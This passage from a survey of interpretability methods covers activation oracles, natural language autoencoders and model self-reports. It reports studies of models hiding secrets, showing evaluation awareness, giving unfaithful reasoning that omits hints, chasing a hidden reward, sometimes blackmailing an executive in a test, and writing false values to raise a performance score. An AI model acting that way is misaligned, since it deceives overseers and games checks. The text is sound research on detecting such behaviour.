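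Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider mix of tasks and called them activation oracles. An oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder for each state, and a question: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the saved state *v* to the oracle's own state *h* at the placeholder:

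*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. If *h* has length 5 and *v* has length 50, the method divides *v* by 10 before adding it. This lets one oracle read states from different layers, even though the states' lengths can differ greatly.

The training set had about a million examples of three tasks. The oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets (such as whether a statement is true), and predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones. Predicting tokens needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

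Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that had since been trained further. They used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to play the game Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever using it. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In a second test, a model followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. They also gave an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's internal state and the original model's on the same harmless prompt, and it identified that the model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice.

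The secret words didn't appear in the prompts, and the oracle had not been trained on states from the Taboo models. Its correct answers are therefore good evidence that the states carried information about the words. But methods that only prompted the model did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

### Reading the state or guessing from the text

Outside such tests, it is often unclear where an oracle's answers come from. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public oracles for Qwen3, an open model, often gave answers too vague to be wrong and confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. Many of their apparent successes could be "text inversion", in which the oracle recovers the words near the recorded token and paraphrases them.

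Suppose a model reads a story about a man lying to his employer, and an oracle reports that the model's state is about deception. The oracle may have recovered the words "he lied" from the state and inferred deception from them itself. Its report would then show that the state carries information about nearby words, but not that the model had computed anything about deception. Other powerful probes raise the same concern, but it is more serious here because the probe is an entire language model.

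*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an online account of the same work, found that the oracles were good at detecting very weak steering. When the researchers pushed a model's states slightly towards "pirate", the oracle detected this before it showed in the model's output. This may help explain the good results on fine-tuned test models, because narrow fine-tuning can have a similar effect to adding a constant vector to every state. Karvonen and colleagues tried to make this less likely by using ordinary conversation for 90% of the Taboo models' training data.

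A simple control is to ask the same questions without the state. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu did this in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), with an oracle for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which turns random noise into a picture over 28 steps. The oracle answered questions about the finished picture from the generator's states partway through. Some questions were about details the prompt hadn't specified, such as the colour of a letter A. The oracle did consistently badly with no states or with states from other pictures. With the right states, it did better than a larger model that looked at the unfinished picture. The difference between the oracle's scores with and without the right states measures what the states contributed beyond guessing.

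Better training data may also help. *Building Better Activation Oracles* used training questions that could be answered from the states but not by paraphrasing nearby text. It reports modest but significant reductions in both vagueness and made-up answers.

### Oracles with blind spots

An oracle that reads the state may not report everything it finds there. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with different secret words, then trained a separate oracle on each version's states. The oracle trained on the model hiding "leaf" became worse, not better, at finding "leaf".

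| States used to train the oracle | Named the secret word | Named the word or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 94% | 99% |
| From a model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| From a model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models trained only on Taboo and trained to give helpful hints, which may be why they are so much higher than the 21% for Gemma. When the models had learned to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

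Linear probes could still find the secret word inside an oracle that failed to name it, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer. One plausible explanation is that "leaf" was in the background of every training example and never helped distinguish one correct answer from another, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Whatever the cause, an oracle's failure to mention a property is weak evidence that the state doesn't carry it.

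### Describing a state well enough to rebuild it

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers, or at least known text around the recorded states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead score descriptions by how well another model can rebuild the state from them.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a state *h* in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short snippets of text. The second, the reconstructor, has the original model's layers up to the one that produced *h*. It receives only the text and maps its own state after processing it to *ĥ*, an estimate of *h*. This design resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses English text instead of a list of feature activations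 as the intermediate representation.

Training tries to make the rebuilding error as small as possible:

error = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the real state as the target. The verbaliser has to choose words, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same state, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

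This objective doesn't require readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries of texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries when asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to what it produced after this first stage. The readable style therefore comes from the summaries, and some of the content may come from Claude's assumptions about how language models work. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

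They report the quality of the rebuilt states as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average state. A reconstructor that always produced *h̄*, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the states' average squared distance from *h̄* is 0.5 and the rebuilding error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The first stage of training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

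### What the rebuilding score shows

A description can get a perfect score and still be false. Suppose someone trains a natural language autoencoder on the snow unit in the wolf classifier. The verbaliser writes "a wolf" whenever the unit is on and "a husky" whenever it is off. The reconstructor learns to turn the first phrase into "on" and the second into "off", so the FVE is 1. But the description is false for 100 of the 1,000 pictures. "Snow" and "no snow" would also score 1, as would "banana" and "teapot". The penalty on the verbaliser's style might prevent the last pair, but we can't use the score to choose "snow" over "a wolf".

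Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue in general terms that successful rebuilding shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out the state, not that it describes the state truly. This is right about the score, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are false.

Chalnev independently developed a similar pair of models. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev calls the descriptions plausible but very lossy, and says they are usually guesses about the surrounding context.

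In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how well a public autoencoder's descriptions separate true claims from false ones. He used the reconstructor to rebuild a state from each of two descriptions, then checked which result was closer to the real state. When one description belonged to the real state and the other to a state from a different conversation, the right one won all 320 comparisons, though a rough description of the topic would probably be enough for that. He then compared each description with a copy in which he had made one claim false. The original won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is hard to distinguish from chance.

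This second test had only 35 cases. Denamganaï also assumed that the verbaliser's original descriptions were true, and some of them probably weren't. The result still suggests that a description can contain a false claim without lowering its score much. The two models don't seem to use a private code, because rewording a description moved the rebuilt state by only 2.1% of the distance to another state's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE.

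A better rebuilding score doesn't guarantee a more useful description either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed several autoencoders for Qwen3-8B through training. They tested whether the descriptions revealed when a book was written, or which technique could have produced the model's answer to a maths problem. Performance on both tests improved early in training and then declined, while the rebuilding score kept improving. They suspect that the autoencoders replaced information useful to a reader with information more useful for rebuilding.

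### False claims in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and compare them with that text. They call the rate of false claims substantial, and it stayed roughly flat throughout training. Most false claims were on the right subject. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

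Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also increased the rebuilding error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking single claims. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes. The evidence for this approach comes from claims about the input, which can be checked directly. It is unknown whether the approach also works for claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

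Despite these errors, the descriptions can't all be paraphrases of nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to 12 Taboo models, each with a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") that it had learned never to write. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoided nearby text by doing arithmetic on the states. They took the state for "king", subtracted the state for "man", added the state for "woman" and checked whether the verbaliser mentioned "queen". Across many such analogies and four models, the verbaliser named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the state for the third word (here, "woman")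 never led to the expected word by itself, the combined state still did so 77% to 82% of the time. No text had produced these combined states, so the verbaliser must have been responding to the numbers in them.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding claims that a language model judged to be true of the text, and penalising false ones, for the last 50 steps of training. The descriptions became substantially more accurate but less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the state by steering. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

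### Checking a description by intervention

Researchers can test a description of what a model is about to do by changing the model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two reconstructions. With enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and roughly half the time it ended with "mouse" or "house" instead.

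This is evidence that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction that affects the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because pushing the state towards "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the state had contained no plan for "rabbit". Replacing the state with the one rebuilt from the edited description is a more direct test. This replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

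In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model along the direction this edit produced. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the model's public interface.

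Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could instead be a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain output, since steering could have the same effect in each case.

Their objection is stronger for "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the model as aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 it never mentioned a test in its output. The rate was lower in real use and fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered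 it away.

Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way. This is the problem of snow and wolves again, because tests usually look more artificial than real requests do. A researcher could try to separate the two properties with real requests that look like exam questions and tests that look like ordinary requests. The verbaliser's use of the word "evaluation" doesn't show which property the state tracks, because a description in terms of artificiality might let the reconstructor rebuild the state just as well.

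### How verbalisers compare with probes

A verbaliser's main advantage is that nobody has to choose in advance which property to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched language, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for a user who was "really" Russian without already suspecting something similar.

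A probe's main advantage is a known error rate. If a linear probe for Russian-speaking users classifies about 90% of new examples correctly, a researcher knows roughly how far to trust its next answer, at least on similar text. A verbaliser may make a dozen equally fluent claims about different properties of a state, and its FVE doesn't measure how often such claims are true. Researchers can measure an oracle's accuracy on one fixed question, but this gives up some of the advantage of open vocabulary, and the result depends on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by about 10%.

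A verbaliser is also far more complex than a linear probe. This lets it pick up information that isn't encoded linearly, but it can also infer things that the model under study never inferred. Harding asks for a plausible stand-in for the model's later layers. A verbaliser that is a copy of the model doesn't meet this requirement, because it passes the state through nearly all of its layers and then writes several sentences, whereas the model has only its remaining layers to process the state at that token.

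The verbaliser's own weights may already contain the answer. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictional Oxford study and was secretly acting on it. Some of the verbaliser's descriptions named the study, but the verbaliser had started as a copy of that model, so its weights also contained the information. The researchers take this as evidence that the verbaliser can draw out hidden knowledge. Giving the same verbaliser states from a model that had not learned about the study would help to show how much the states contributed.

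Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens tries to combine an open vocabulary with a separate check. A model proposes phrases such as "black hole", and the method then builds a direction for each phrase and ranks them by how well their directions match the state. The ranking doesn't depend on how likely the model was to write a phrase, so a phrase can't rank highly just because it is fluent. In tests on five models, the right concept was among the top ten results for 36.6% or 54.5% of prompts, depending on the version. Replacing one concept's direction with another's also shifted the models' answers towards those expected for the new concept.

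A verbaliser mainly tests one of Harding's three criteria, information. If its descriptions are right more often when it is given the state than when it isn't, the state carries information about the property. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could often identify a writer's native language, or the period in which a book was written, more accurately from descriptions of its states than from the text. The states evidently carried information that the model failed to use when asked directly.

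As Munigety notes, a verbaliser's mention of a property doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it. Bazzani and Mossing came close to testing this by giving Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked another model to judge from a description of its internal state whether the mark was responsible. They established whether it was by removing the mark and running Qwen3-8B again. Performance on the judging task stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that the internal states may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

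This method also leaves misrepresentation untested, because the error in a false description may come from the model's state or from the verbaliser. If a verbaliser describes "waltzes" as a verb in "John danced waltzes across the room", the state may have misrepresented the word, or the verbaliser may have misdescribed a correct state. Comparing the description with the sentence can't distinguish these cases, and counting every false claim as the verbaliser's mistake would hide the model's errors, which an investigator might be looking for. Bazzani and Mossing's reward for true claims could make this worse by teaching the verbaliser to describe the text correctly even when the state gets it wrong. Harding's "correct intervention" avoids the problem because it edits the state directly, without a verbaliser.

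## Asking the model itself and comparing the answers

A language model can also describe its own states without a separate verbaliser, and such a description is called a self-report. If we ask a model how it did a sum or why it chose an answer, it will nearly always write something fluent. The same network has the state and writes the description, so the description could be based directly on that state. But a model can also write a convincing account of itself without drawing on the state.

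### Where a self-report comes from

Suppose a model recommends a hotel and then writes that it chose the hotel for its quiet location. The internal state that led to the choice may have caused this explanation, or the model may have drawn on general knowledge of what travellers like or on the hotel's description in the prompt. The explanation could be the same either way, but it is evidence about the state only if the state helped cause it.

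People also explain themselves from general knowledge. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen based on quality, and none mentioned position.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's report about its own state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must also depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but may only be repeating what it learned in training. The state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written, because a model could infer from its own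 odd answers that something was wrong. Finally, the model must register the fact about its own state before putting it into words.

To explain the last condition, Lindsey imagines stimulating units that push a model to produce the word "love" while asking the model what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that word had become likely. He acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this condition. A researcher who just wants to know what a state represents may not need the model to meet it, but if the model doesn't, she learns little more from its self-report than she would from ordinary steering.

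One way to look for other sources is to test whether a second model can describe the first one's states equally well from the same text. If it can, the first has shown no special access to them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) cites results on both sides. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues found that some smaller models failed to introspect about their knowledge of language.

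### How a model adds 36 and 59

In a well-known case, a model's explanation didn't match its computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation built from sparse features, then followed how the features influenced each other. One path estimated the rough size of the sum. A parallel path used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together the paths gave 95. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

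Schools teach people to carry the 1, and the training text must contain many explanations of that method. The researchers' account of the computation could be wrong in places, because it rests on an approximation of the network, but Haiku's explanation is poor evidence against their account. We could show a different model the sum and the answer and ask how someone might have got 95. If that model also described carrying the 1, we would have no reason to think Haiku drew on its own computation to explain its answer.

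### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model uses each step as input when it produces the next, so the text is more than a report. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the text is in ordinary sentences, so in the best case it would serve as a log of the model's thoughts. He thinks the main obstacle is that the text often misstates the model's reasons, and that it probably omits many of them.

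In one experiment from a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but justified their answers with arguments that didn't mention the pattern.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

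These results show that a model can leave out something that affected its answer, but they don't show that the rest of its reasoning is false. A model can also easily use a hint without writing out any steps. When it can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, at least some of the steps it relies on have to appear in the text. To test how much answers depend on written reasoning, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes in a 2023 study, and found that the effect on the final answer varied widely between tasks.

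### Inserting a known concept

A model's report about its own state is hard to check when nobody knows what the state represents. Lindsey avoided this by putting a known concept into the model. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's state after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the vector to its states and asked whether it detected anything.

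He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. With 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought.

Naming the injected concept is less impressive than detecting the injection, because steering a model towards "bread" makes it more likely to write "bread" anyway. It is harder to see why the vector would make the model answer "yes" when asked about an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) cites an argument that detection is the strongest existing test for reports that bypass the state, because the vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

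The injection might have made the model agree more often, or led it to answer "yes" because that gave it an opening to talk about bread. Lindsey tested the first explanation with unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and the injection didn't produce more "yes" answers. To test the second, he asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

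In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated question. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into its states from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's explanation must have depended on its earlier states. The second explanation was still false, because Lindsey had written the reply himself, so a report can depend on a model's states and be wrong about what happened.

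### Detecting something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, leaving out incoherent responses. The first two rows below give the results for the best layer on each measure.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
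| Claimed to detect one when there was none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed the concept wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

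Two further results from Qwen support this. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the injection was in an early layer and 43 when it was in a later one. When the researchers steered the model only during the prompt, detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the middle and later layers. So the correct names seem to come largely from steering during the response.

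Even the evidence for detection is weaker than the zeros in the table suggest. With no false claims in 30 trials, the true rate of false claims could be as high as about 10%. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to claim that another model had received one as that it had received one itself. At a layer and strength where this didn't happen, the injection still made Qwen claim in 29% of trials that it felt it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect thoughts in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to agree probably explains only some of its reports.

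In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers carried more information about the concept. After one of nine concepts was injected earlier in the conversation, the answers carried up to 1.66 of the log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits needed to identify it perfectly. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering may have made the right word more likely without the model recognising anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues themselves cite a study in which models couldn't reliably tell changes to their states from matched changes to their input.

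Macar and colleagues again found moderate detection rates and no false claims. Detection was strongest when the model played the assistant role it had learned in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In Lindsey's tests, no model without post-training had a detection rate higher than its rate of false claims.

### States that can reach speech

Another approach is to look for the states that a model is able to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with the Jacobian lens. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculate how a small change in the state at one token *t* affects the final layer's state at that token and every later one, *t*′, and average the results over a thousand texts:

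*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t

Multiplying a state by *J*_ℓ and applying the model's output layer gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means states like this one tend to make the model produce that token now or later. Averaging over many texts helps separate what the model could say from what it is about to say. Each token also has its own direction, and Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states that combine a few of these directions the J-space.

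Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

That could have followed from their method, since they chose the directions for their effect on the output. So they also took concept vectors like Lindsey's and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

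The same directions affect answers that don't mention the concept. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens but not in the text. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

The lens can also pick up things a model doesn't mention. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive. Before the model wrote anything, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. The model normally never blackmailed the executive, but it sometimes did when the researchers removed the directions for these and related words. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file to improve a performance score, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it wrote the false values. Anthropic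 interprets this as a sign of the model's intentions, but the word alone doesn't show whether the model intended to manipulate anything or had only classified what it was writing.

### What a list of features leaves out

Chalmers illustrates this problem with a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To tell these apart, we need to know which proposition it represents. A proposition is something that can be true or false, or that the system can aim to make true.

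A list of concepts also leaves out who does what to whom. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. If a state were the sum of one vector per word, the two sentences would produce the same state, because the order of addition makes no difference. Gong and colleagues point out that a sum also can't distinguish "black hole" from "hole black".

This limit applies to lists, not to internal evidence in general. Chalmers describes work by Feng and others (2024), who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". Williams and colleagues still consider it an open question how networks combine representations of objects and properties into representations of facts.

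The system's attitude to a proposition matters too. Chalmers observes that believing a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal. A system might also represent the war only as a supposition, to work out what would follow. Most probes look for something like belief. It isn't obvious how to train a probe for goals, because researchers would need examples in which they already knew the system's goals.

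Ordinary language expresses all of this easily. "I considered deleting the file but decided not to" contains a negation, an agent and two attitudes. Such a report may be false, but it gives researchers a detailed claim to test. Suppose a model reports that it is assuming a premise only for the sake of argument. If the report is true, editing the model's state for the premise should change the argument's conclusion, but not the model's answer when asked what is actually true.

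### What words leave out

A model can also use information that isn't in a form it can report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued a passage, it started new lines in about the right places, so it must have been tracking line length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and an edit that would have changed any number in the forties to one in the sixties didn't affect where the lines ended. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and it answered 46. The same edit changed its answer to 65. The researchers found the same pattern across 11 passages.

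Asking the question had changed the model's internal states. A self-report can therefore be accurate about the text without describing the state that guided the model before anyone asked. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same effect with grammar. "Past" appeared in the lens when they asked the model when a story took place, but not when the model only had to continue the story, although it used the right tense both times.

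A signal may disappear before it reaches the output. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which their models denied detecting an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers.

There may also be no word for what a state represents. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it may show "black" when the model is representing a black hole. A longer description would fix this, but it wouldn't help with an image pattern that nobody has named. A researcher can still measure how well a state correlates with such a pattern if she can tell which pictures contain it.

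### When the report and the internal evidence disagree

When a model's report conflicts with the internal evidence, we should first check whether the two concern the same state. Both could be right if, for example, a probe read the state at one token while the model was writing a story, but the report depends on a different state that formed when someone asked a question.

If they do seem to concern the same state, we can edit it and see whether the report and the behaviour change together.

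| | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Report changes | The state affects both | The state affects only the report |
| Report stays the same | The state affects the behaviour, and the report probably has another source | Neither depends on the state, the edit failed, or another component made up for it |

The last step is to check whether something causes the report without going through the state. We can ask another model the same question about the same text, or change the text while holding the state fixed. If the report follows the text, it probably doesn't describe the state.

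In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Someone unaware of the edit might conclude that the model was lying or didn't know which language it was using.

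The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language or continue the passage, but the edit suggests that the two tasks didn't use the same state. The edit changed the model's report and its answers to other questions about the language. When asked for a famous author in that language, for example, the model gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the edit didn't affect the continuation, and the model could still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

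The state they edited therefore affected the report and the answers about the language, but apparently not the continuation. However, they edited only the states for the question, so the model might have continued in Spanish by using its unedited states for the passage. The experiment on line length makes this explanation less likely, because that edit covered the whole text and still affected only the answers. A stronger test would be to find and edit the states that guide the continuation. If these are separate from the states that affect the report, the model should start writing in French while still reporting that the passage is in Spanish.

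Here the false report came from an edited state, so we need not assume that it bypassed that state. Agreement between report and behaviour needs the same test as disagreement, because before the edit the model reported "Spanish" and wrote Spanish, and it would have been easy to assume that one state caused both.

### Whether a sincere report shows concept use

A person's report is sincere if she believes it. For a model, we could call a report sincere if the internal state that produces it also guides the model's other behaviour in a way that fits the report. By that standard, the report "the passage is in Spanish" is sincere in the unedited model, because the same state affects which author the model names.

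A sincere report in this sense is evidence that the model uses the concept, mainly because the state behind the report also has other uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested such reuse with countries, months, animals and numbers. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. Across all four categories, such swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. This is good evidence that the model has reusable representations of some countries, but it doesn't show that the model has them for everything it can name.

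An accurate report that depends on the right state isn't enough to show that a network has the concept it reports. Suppose an engineer makes the wolf classifier print "I see snow" whenever its snow unit is on. The printed sentence depends directly on the unit and is accurate for all 1,000 pictures, but the classifier can't use the word "snow" in any other way. A language model can use the word in many other sentences, which is some evidence that it has the concept, even if its report about a particular state is wrong.

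If a model doesn't report a concept, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't use it. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to refuse to take part in his experiments, and that versions trained to refuse less did better. Post-training may therefore affect whether a model reports a state even when the state is much the same.
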